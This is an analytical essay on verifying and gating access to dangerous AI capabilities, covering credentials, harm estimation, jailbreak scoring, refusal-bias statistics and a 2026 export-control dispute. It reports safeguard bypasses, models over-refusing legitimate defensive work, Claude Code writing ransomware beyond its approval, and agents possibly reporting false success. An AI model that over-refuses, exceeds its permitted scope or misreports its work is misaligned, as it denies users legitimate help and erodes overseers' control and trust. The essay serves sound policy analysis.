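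This is much less evidence than Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, and a dishonest virologist with a real job would pass. The advantage is that a chemist could get access to chemistry without also getting virology. Anthropic already does a coarse version of this when it relaxes its cybersecurity filters but leaves the biology ones on.

### Why approved users still need strong credentials

After approving an applicant, the operator uses a credential to recognise them each time they send a request. If the credential is easy to steal, a thief can get the same access without being vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their login rules while adding more checks on applicants.

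Anthropic will end seven-day keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. The tier already requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, and from that date the second proof must resist phishing. The application checklist says only that the tier will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys, but the set-up instructions for the Claude Console, where customers manage their API use, rule out all API keys.

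Anthropic's published rules for the two higher tiers, Red Team and Specialized Access, appear to conflict. In the application checklist, an organisation attests that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days, which suggests that these tiers will still accept keys after the entry tier has banned them. But the Console instructions require organisations to turn API keys off for both tiers, and a workspace remains inactive until it complies. The checklist may refer to keys that the organisation uses elsewhere, though Anthropic doesn't explain this. In the Console, at least, the stricter rule applies because Anthropic's software enforces it. *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* confirms that a programme applies only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements.

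Anthropic recommends that programs switch to Workload Identity Federation, a version of the temporary credentials described earlier. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains the steps. An administrator links a program's existing identity, such as its role in Amazon's cloud, to an account on Anthropic's platform. To get access, the program presents a signed token from its identity provider. Anthropic verifies the token, checks that its details match the administrator's rules, and issues a short-lived token with only that account's permissions.

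Customers outside the verification programme can also use federation. According to Anthropic's documentation, it gives the same API access as static keys. An organisation that switches to federation still needs approval before it can use the restricted capabilities.

In April, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) that individual members with access to its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to give up passwords from 1 June. They could use a physical security key or a passkey, a login credential based on a pair of cryptographic keys, which could be stored in software. In August, OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for all individual accounts in Daybreak from 1 September, though existing users had until 1 October to comply. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager no longer qualifies. The passkey must stay on a hardware security key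 that can't export it, and OpenAI checks signed information about the device's model during registration.

Applicants have to finish this set-up before they can start identity verification. If they later turn the protection off or remove their only qualifying key, they can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. Biometric Update notes that OpenAI uses identity proofing to help decide whether to grant access, while the hardware key protects the approved account at later logins.

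Organisations that use OpenAI's models through the API don't have the same protection. They still send requests to GPT-5.6 Cyber with an ordinary API key from an approved project. If that key leaked, whoever found it might be able to use the model without passing the checks the organisation went through. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also only accepts requests from approved internet addresses, so a thief would need a way to send them through the organisation's network as well.

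## How much harm a wrongful unlock can do

A thief who found a key that unlocks exploit writing would gain a lot if no other tool could write the same exploits, but almost nothing if a free one could. The harm from a wrongful unlock is therefore what the access adds to the *baseline*, meaning what the applicant could have done without it. An operator that ignores the baseline may gate capabilities that anyone can get elsewhere.

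### Harm over the baseline

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one kind of cyberattack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The added harm is the result with AI minus the result without it. Suppose a gang makes 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. If a wrongful unlock lets the gang make 20 attempts a year and raises its success rate to 10%, the expected harm rises to $2 million, of which the unlock added $1.5 million.

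An attack usually has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With four stages and a 50% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time, and a model that makes one stage certain doubles that to 12.5%. If one of the other stages is obtaining a dangerous virus, with a chance of one in 1,000, the same help raises the chance of success only from one in 8,000 to one in 4,000. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because there may be several routes to the same material and only one has to work.

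The same access also helps some people more than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as already partway up a ladder of expertise, money, materials and equipment. AI can supply some of what an actor lacks. In August 2026, for example, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 that worked. They were experts with specially trained models, a supply of synthetic DNA and a laboratory. A novice with the same models would still have lacked the expertise, the DNA and the laboratory. Access probably adds most for an applicant who lacks only what the model can provide.

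Anthropic tested how much its access tiers unlock. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of 10 multistage hacking challenges. With ordinary access, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the filters stopped the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the filters blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded. The test compared access tiers for the same model, so it doesn't show how many of those 34 an attacker could have completed with a rival model or a public tool.

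### Five components of consequence

*Severity* is how badly each victim suffers. NIST has agencies assess each group of users separately, and gives the example of an online service that runs a water treatment plant. An intruder with a technician's account could endanger the people who drink the water, while one with an auditor's account could presumably only read the plant's records.

Wrongful unlocks of equal severity can differ in the *number of people affected*. On a tax website, someone who breaks into a citizen's account can see one person's return, while someone who breaks into a tax preparer's account can see every client's return.

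*Reversibility* depends partly on whether the operator keeps control of what it provides. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, correct its safeguards and cut users off. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can do none of this to a copy once somebody has downloaded the model's weights. They cite work in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for under $200 of computing. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Continuous gating doesn't work on a downloaded copy, so the operator has to get all its evidence before handing over the weights.

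The operator can intervene only if it notices the wrongful use before the damage is done. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. Copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, takes many queries, so an operator that looks for such patterns can close the account before the copy is finished. But slow misuse still succeeds if nobody notices it. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly still had it two weeks after the launch.

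*Availability elsewhere* sets the baseline, which is the harm an attacker could do without the model. An attacker can already pay a criminal service to flood a website with traffic, so a model that helps with this adds little, while a model that finds software flaws no other model can find adds a great deal. Anthropic drew this distinction when it set the filters for its Claude Fable 5 model. It aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, but not all flaw-finding, because defenders need it.

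A capability counts as available elsewhere only if the applicant could get it. For example, a rival's exploit-writing model behind its own gate doesn't count as available to a criminal who can't pass that gate.

### NIST's five steps from impact to assurance

NIST's process for choosing identity checks is the most established way to grade the consequences of a failure. An agency using it first describes the service, its user groups and everyone a failure could affect.

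In the second step, the agency rates the harm an intruder could do by gaining access as a member of each group. Temoshok and colleagues require it to consider at least five categories of harm: disruption of the agency's mission, damage to trust or reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. The agency rates each category as Low (a limited effect), Moderate (serious) or High (severe or catastrophic), then combines the ratings into one level for the group.

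The third step turns that level into assurance levels, which set how strong the identity check and the login must be. A further set of levels covers logins that pass through another organisation's identity system.

| Impact | Example of harm to health | Identity check | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Heals by itself or with minor treatment | Level 1: the identity exists and the applicant has some link to it | Level 1: one factor is enough |
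| Moderate | Needs significant medical attention | Level 2: more evidence and stricter verification | Level 2: two separate factors |
| High | Severe injury, trauma or death | Level 3: a trained agent meets the applicant on site and collects a biometric | Level 3: resists phishing, with a private key that can't be exported |

In the fourth step, the agency examines how these checks would affect privacy and the user's experience, and how well they would resist current threats. It can then raise or lower a level or substitute another control, as long as it records why. In the fifth, it tracks results such as fraud, failed checks and complaints, and adjusts the system.

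NIST allows an agency to combine its ratings by using the highest one or a weighted average, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a service rates Low in four categories and High for danger to life. Using the highest rating gives High. If Low counts as 1 and High as 3, an equally weighted average gives 1.4, which is closer to Low. Averaging suits harms that can offset one another, but a low risk to an agency's reputation doesn't offset a high danger to life.

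The first two steps would work for a model that writes exploits, but the third is a poor fit. NIST's levels protect only against impostors, so a High rating would bring a stricter identity check but no vetting. NIST also doesn't require identity proofing when a service can work without personal information. A model can write an exploit without the user's name, so an agency that followed this rule literally might not check identity at all.

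NIST's process also doesn't subtract a baseline. This makes sense for the services it was meant for, since an intruder who wants to control a water plant usually has no equivalent plant to use instead. The process, as federal agencies apply it, doesn't cover AI agents. GSA's *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2026), the government's guide to carrying it out, excludes devices, automated processes and machine learning.

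### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so it is a wrongful unlock in which the user never applied for access. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The score has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that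 is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and scores the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would score zero, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

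The first two axes matter most for an access decision. The other two would be at or near their maximum, because an applicant whom the operator approves by mistake doesn't have to discover a jailbreak or learn how to use it. The operator partly controls breadth. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, describes an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked when added to almost any forbidden request. An approval that relaxes only the cybersecurity filters is much narrower.

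The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores four comparable dimensions from zero to three and gives the most weight to capability gain. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The scale's baseline also changes over time, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. One reason, according to the Forum's earlier report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), is that what is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice.

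A moving baseline is a problem when developers set it by each other's products. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Each could argue that its release adds nothing because the other's model is available. Both could then drop their gates, even though neither model would have been public if both had kept them. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's assessment of risk already depends partly on what other developers do, and they propose common minimum thresholds to prevent a race to the bottom. An operator can reduce the problem by counting only what is already public, not what a competitor might release.

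### Grading the kind of access and the kind of system

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, grade the access that outside evaluators need to test AI models. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Their matrix pairs types of access, such as sending queries, reading a model's weights or changing them, with risks such as theft, manipulation and stolen credentials.

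High in this matrix means the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access makes a real contribution, and Low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The grades measure how much the access contributes to the threat, not how bad the result would be. For example, seeing evaluation results rates High for accidental exposure, and changing a model's weights rates High for turning the model into a weapon, but the second could do far more damage.

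The paper calls its ratings "merely indicative", and they cover access to closed models in general, without adjusting for how dangerous a particular model is. Overall, it rates sending queries among the lowest-risk types of access. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview probably had only query access, which was worrying because of what the model could do.

Toh and Jain grade the system instead. Their lowest tier, AI for Learning, covers deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The AI for Exploration tier serves research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The Full-Scale Frontier AI tier is for vetted organisations, and its weights stay private.

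They assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest result decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

A moderately capable agent that can acquire resources or create further agents would move towards the top tier because of its autonomy. A developer can't lower the tier by describing a powerful system as educational. Toh and Jain would have an independent body assign the tiers, because tiers that developers assign to their own systems lack outside verification.

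Taking the highest result prevents the averaging problem, but a single tier for the whole system is too coarse for many access decisions. In Anthropic's test, one model completed 0, 4 or 34 of 50 attempts depending on the filters, and Toh and Jain would give that model one tier. They also have no axis for whether the capability is available elsewhere. If somebody published the weights of an equally capable model, the system's tier would stay the same, while the capability gain on Anthropic's scale could fall to zero.

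An operator could combine the two approaches by grading the system on what it can do and the access on how much of that capability it unlocks. The operator would still have to work out the baseline separately.

### How much a single grade can hide

NIST's highest rating for harm to health starts at a severe injury, so an accident that kills one worker and an attack that kills a million people are both rated High. NIST allows agencies to define finer levels, and an AI developer would need them. Anthropic's exponential levels help, but even if each were ten times worse than the last, CJS-4 would be only a thousand times worse than CJS-1, while the death tolls in these two examples differ by a factor of a million.

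Laws set specific thresholds for harm, though these also vary widely. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers' own thresholds are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for relying on "material uplift", meaning a significant gain over other available tools, without defining how much counts as material.

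### Small grants that add up

Grades of harm usually apply to one grant or event, but harm can build up across many. Hurel and colleagues found that access that seems low-risk can enable something worse. For instance, evaluation results that reveal a model's weaknesses would help someone who also has permission to query it. The decomposition attacks that Wybitul describes are similar, but they combine harmless questions rather than harmless permissions.

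Some schemes partly account for this. Anthropic's assessors can raise a score when jailbreaks combine, and NIST counts several moderate harms to health as one High harm. The operator can use either rule only if it knows that the pieces belong together, so it should grade the new request along with everything the applicant can already do, and look for accounts that seem to be working together.

Small harms can also add up across thousands of users. Anterola and colleagues estimate that making a model as capable as Mythos Preview publicly available would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of that harm would come from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. Most of these attacks would be far too small to reach SB 53's threshold, which applies to single incidents. An operator that graded only the worst possible attack would therefore miss most of the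 estimated harm.

That figure is an illustration. The authors chose many of the inputs themselves and assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI, although defenders probably gain most against these common attacks. Without the common attacks, the estimate is still about $18 billion. It covers everyone who would misuse a public release, and nobody knows how many people that is, so an operator can't divide the total to find the harm per wrongful unlock.

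### Disagreement about rare catastrophes

Even the baseline for ordinary cybercrime is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cybercrime happens every day and researchers can survey its victims, but they have much less evidence for estimating the harm from an event that has never happened.

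Expert models don't settle how much harm a wrongful unlock can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI raises the risk in a range of attack scenarios. It found that a factor such as the number of attackers or their chance of success was often crucial in one scenario but unimportant, or even harmful to the attacker, in another.

Two biology studies support different grades of harm, depending on whether the operator thinks written knowledge or laboratory skill is the main obstacle. In one, described by CSIS, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a 153-participant laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The results are compatible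 because writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and newer models may help more with both. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to give a figure for biological harm.

An operator should estimate the harm from a wrongful unlock as a range and say what would raise or lower the estimate. If the top of the range includes mass deaths and the access can't be withdrawn, a low central estimate is a weak reason to skip an evidence-based gate.

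### What a grade can decide

A grade is most useful at the extremes. When the possible harm is small, easy to reverse or freely available elsewhere, the operator can issue a static token without further analysis. At the other extreme, Toh and Jain argue that some systems would be too dangerous to deploy under any access rules, in which case a better gate wouldn't help. Between the two, a grade can rank capabilities and show which component makes each one dangerous. If the problem is irreversibility, for instance, the operator may be able to host the model instead of releasing it, and so need less evidence about each user.

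A grade can't determine who should get access. Anterola and colleagues intend their estimates to inform thresholds, not to decide releases. They compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of 10 attempts, one of the results that led OpenAI to classify it as High under its formal rules and add safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of 10. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities but still restricted access more tightly than OpenAI did.

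The grade also doesn't measure how often a gate would stop people who shouldn't have access. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, a gated release of a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under a public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They don't claim that any existing access programme achieves this.

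## What a gate costs

A gate strict enough to reduce exposure that much would also keep out many people with good reasons for access, so the operator would bear only part of the burden.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers, filters and monitoring | The operator, which may also lose frustrated customers |
| Delay and paperwork | Applicants, and clients waiting for their work |
| Wrongful refusals | Applicants, and everyone who relies on the systems they protect |
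| Stored identity documents and usage data | The people in the records, if somebody steals them |
| Power over access | Everyone who depends on the company or government that decides |

### Staff, customers and waiting

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners, with fewer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The company also planned a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

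Strict safeguards can also drive customers away from the operator. Founder Joseph Perla said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. When they leave, the developer loses revenue and can no longer see their work.

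Applicants mostly lose time. Red Team Access takes two weeks or more, and a testing firm needs about another week for approval of each service it offers to clients. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Attackers can act during these delays. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictions on AI models hamper security teams while they respond to an attack. A team can avoid some of the delay by applying before it needs access, but that won't help if the filters still block its work after approval.

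### How often filters block legitimate work

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one such block from April. Helton, a security practitioner, had asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when developers work on shared code. Anthropic's filter blocked this harmless request and suggested applying for verification. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for Helton, even though the approval didn't allow it.

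The complaints continued after Anthropic expanded its programme in October. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were building. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer objected to waiting several days, handing over a passport and accepting data retention to get permission to secure their own service. Anthropic says that everyday secure development doesn't require verification, but its filters sometimes misclassify such work.

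Accounts like these show what a wrongful block is like, but not how common it is. The best measurement comes from Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, although the three models they tested date from 2024. They used 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open model Llama 3.3. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

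The models refused requests more often when students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the student's defensive role or something similar, against 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, but the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out any mention of permission. Some of that drop may have come from asking again, since a model can answer the same request differently each time.

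This finding partly supports having a gate. Anyone can type that they have permission, which is some reason for a model not to rely on the claim. An operator that checks the applicant separately can relax the filters for that account without relying on claims in the request. A gate blocks legitimate work that open access would allow. But if the alternative is strict filters for everyone, a gate lets some of that work go ahead.

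Only rough figures exist for newer models. Anthropic said that its safeguards were triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That average includes the many users who never ask about security or biology. In a small, informal test in June, the pseudonymous author seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5. The filters blocked 43, including every question on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 15 on computer security. But *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to cybersecurity.

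When the filters block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. If the block is a mistake, the user loses almost nothing on a high-school biology question, which Claude Opus 4.8 could answer anyway, but the loss can be serious for someone designing a drug.

Many of these errors were deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through and a minor jailbreak is less likely to reach anything harmful. This safety margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In effect, biologists went without help in their field so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

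Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August, it reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, which ruled out most professional research, but Anthropic now has a separate verification programme for life scientists. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it expected some users to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, though it acknowledged that the filters would still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. These figures include justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so they don't measure the rate of wrongful refusal.

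### Identity documents as a target

NIST requires agencies to weigh the risks that an identity check itself creates, and theft is one of the clearest. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord revealed that hackers had stolen photos of identity documents that users had supplied to prove their age. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports Discord's estimate of about 70,000 affected users, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos. According to Fortune (2026), Discord said that the hackers had breached 5CA, an outside company it used for customer support, and not Discord itself.

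A person can change a stolen password but not a face or a date of birth. An impostor can also submit stolen documents to other gates, which is one reason for an operator to insist on seeing the physical document, as Anthropic does. A list of approved security testers would also be valuable to criminals, because it would show them whose logins give access to a model that writes exploits.

An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the result of the check and deleting the document. In a later test of identity checks, Discord said submitted information could be stored for up to seven days before deletion. Records of what users asked the model are harder to delete, because the operator needs them to detect misuse. Those records may contain a company's unreleased code. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this option wasn't yet generally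 available when the company last updated its programme rules.

### When a refusal helps an attacker

Refusing a defender can raise the overall risk if attackers have another tool that does the same job. For example, when an exploit for popular software becomes public, the engineer techtipsy needs to know whether somebody could adapt it to attack techtipsy's own services. The engineer writes that Claude refuses to help with this, while criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed. The refusal then leaves the engineer less prepared and does not hinder the criminals.

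Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI agents that defend systems. A person can reword a request or do the job by hand, but an agent might fail and still report that it has secured the system.

The argument is weaker when the restricted model can do something that no other tool can. Attackers then lose the capability too, though the flaws it would have found remain in the software until somebody else discovers them. A defender with engineers ready to write patches also loses much more from a refusal than one that already has a long list of unfixed flaws. Help Net Security reports that partners in Project Glasswing, which first gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. But when it launched a further programme for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that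 this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Organisations now find flaws faster than they can verify and patch them.

### Giving defenders a lead

Developers can limit this drawback by giving defenders earlier or better access than everyone else, a strategy called differential access. It has three main forms, which developers can combine.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
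|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, often with early access or funding for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Vetted defenders, with more for those who can use it securely | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by Default | The highest risks, such as giving a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few selected defenders, under close monitoring | Other defenders are unprepared if an attacker obtains a similar capability |

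To choose, a developer first grades the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity, from none up to that of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest grade. It then considers how much an attack on each defender would harm others, and how securely that defender could use the model. These two factors often conflict. An attack on a water utility or a hospital can hurt many people, but such organisations often lack the staff and security to keep a dangerous tool safe.

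One answer is to give access to the companies that supply or protect those organisations. Whoever runs the model could also test the organisations' systems and share the findings without giving them the capability. Developers could give start-ups early access and funding to build security products for critical infrastructure, or give many independent researchers monitored access to exploit-writing to secure open-source software. For urgent threats, they could bring together a small group of major software and security companies.

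Anthropic has tried several of these. In October, it began offering open-source projects free security scans with its strongest models, and it is sending engineers to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

### Anthropic's short list and OpenAI's longer one

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many defenders should have access. Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

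Anthropic gave three reasons for limiting access to Mythos. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It thought the makers of the most widely used software should spend that time fixing its flaws. And it believed no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. But attackers can choose from millions of targets that weren't on the list. Some of those targets benefit when a partner patches software they use, but they can't use Mythos to check their own systems. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

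OpenAI had also begun with a select group of partners, but in April it decided to include many more defenders. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that the company opened its programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies down to local offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that powerful defences should not be reserved for the biggest companies, and that OpenAI should not decide alone who gets its tools. Her argument depends on OpenAI being able to verify thousands of applicants well enough, and on those applicants being able to keep their access secure. The counterargument is that each new office adds employees who could misuse the model and logins that a thief could steal, and these offices often have weaker security than a large technology company.

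Both companies wanted a gate, but they disagreed about how much the extra defenders were worth compared with the extra wrongful unlocks. Neither had published an estimate of both.

### The June restrictions

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, so could its adversaries.

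The restriction applied to only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This wrongly refused access to all the users the restriction didn't cover.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated the work with other models, including its own older models and China's Kimi K2.7, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk beyond what publicly available models already posed. If they are right, the bypass added almost no harm. The government could still have worried that one successful bypass would lead to a worse one, and Anthropic accepts that it probably can't make any model immune to jailbreaks. But that worry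 would have been a reason to test the safeguards further, and government testers who did so agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, while Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

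The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to address the bypass. The filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging.

### Two different objections

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the restrictions could make the United States lose its lead over China. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he argues that innovation is the way to win the global AI race and that departing from this strategy is dangerous. The article also reports that two security evaluations found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, the restrictions slowed American companies without denying China much.

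A short delay in releasing a model needn't delay the research behind the next one. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's general model. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if delays were long or unpredictable. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, and some welcomed government involvement on those terms.

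The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) is less concerned with American companies falling behind than with a few of them gaining too much power.

The Stimson article's first argument is that restriction gains little time and diverts money and attention from making systems more resilient. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. One reply is that six months is still useful if defenders spend it patching, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Restricting a model also doesn't prevent anyone from funding repairs. Anthropic did both when it committed $35 million in credits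 to open-source security in August. But in October it admitted that finding flaws had outpaced fixing them, which supports Stimson's view that access is only part of the problem.

The second argument is that whoever controls the gate can use it for other purposes. The export controls followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military uses of Claude, so critics had reason to ask whether officials were also punishing the company. Other countries learned that the US government could cut off their access to American models without warning, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese ones.

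Companies can misuse this power too. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic secretly moved some users to a weaker model if it detected frontier AI research or attempts at distillation. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit Fast AI, objected that the practice would widen the gap between researchers inside the company and those outside. Users who don't know they have been moved can't challenge the decision or choose another model, and may publish results under the wrong model's name. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguards visible two days after launch.

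The usual arguments for company control, that somebody has to decide and that the developer knows its model best, justify letting the developer assess the danger. They don't explain why applicants should have no independent appeal or why the developer should keep its reasons secret.

### Access since the dispute

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. In October, it merged Glasswing into the three-tier verification programme. Existing Glasswing members joined the top tier and needed no new review for the models they already used. Individual researchers and small companies could apply for defensive access to Mythos 5.1.

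Much less has changed for people who don't apply. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its general models still block most cyber work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approved user's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

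## Calculating when the gate is worth its cost

An operator such as Anthropic or OpenAI can use a single inequality to compare the harm a gate prevents with the gate's costs. It requires several estimates, most of them rough, but writing them down shows which ones the decision depends on.

### The rule for one applicant

The rule compares a gate with a static token for an average applicant. Some applicants are hostile, meaning they would misuse the capability, and the operator can't tell in advance which ones.

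| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of applicants who are hostile | 0.1% |
| a₀ and a₁ | Chance that a hostile applicant gets in, with the token (0) and with the gate (1) | 90% and 20% |
| r₁ − r₀ | Added chance that the gate refuses a legitimate applicant | 5% |
| V | Value of access for a legitimate applicant | $2,000 |
| k | Added cost of checking one applicant | $200 |
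| H | Expected harm per wrongful unlock, beyond the baseline | To be compared with the break-even |

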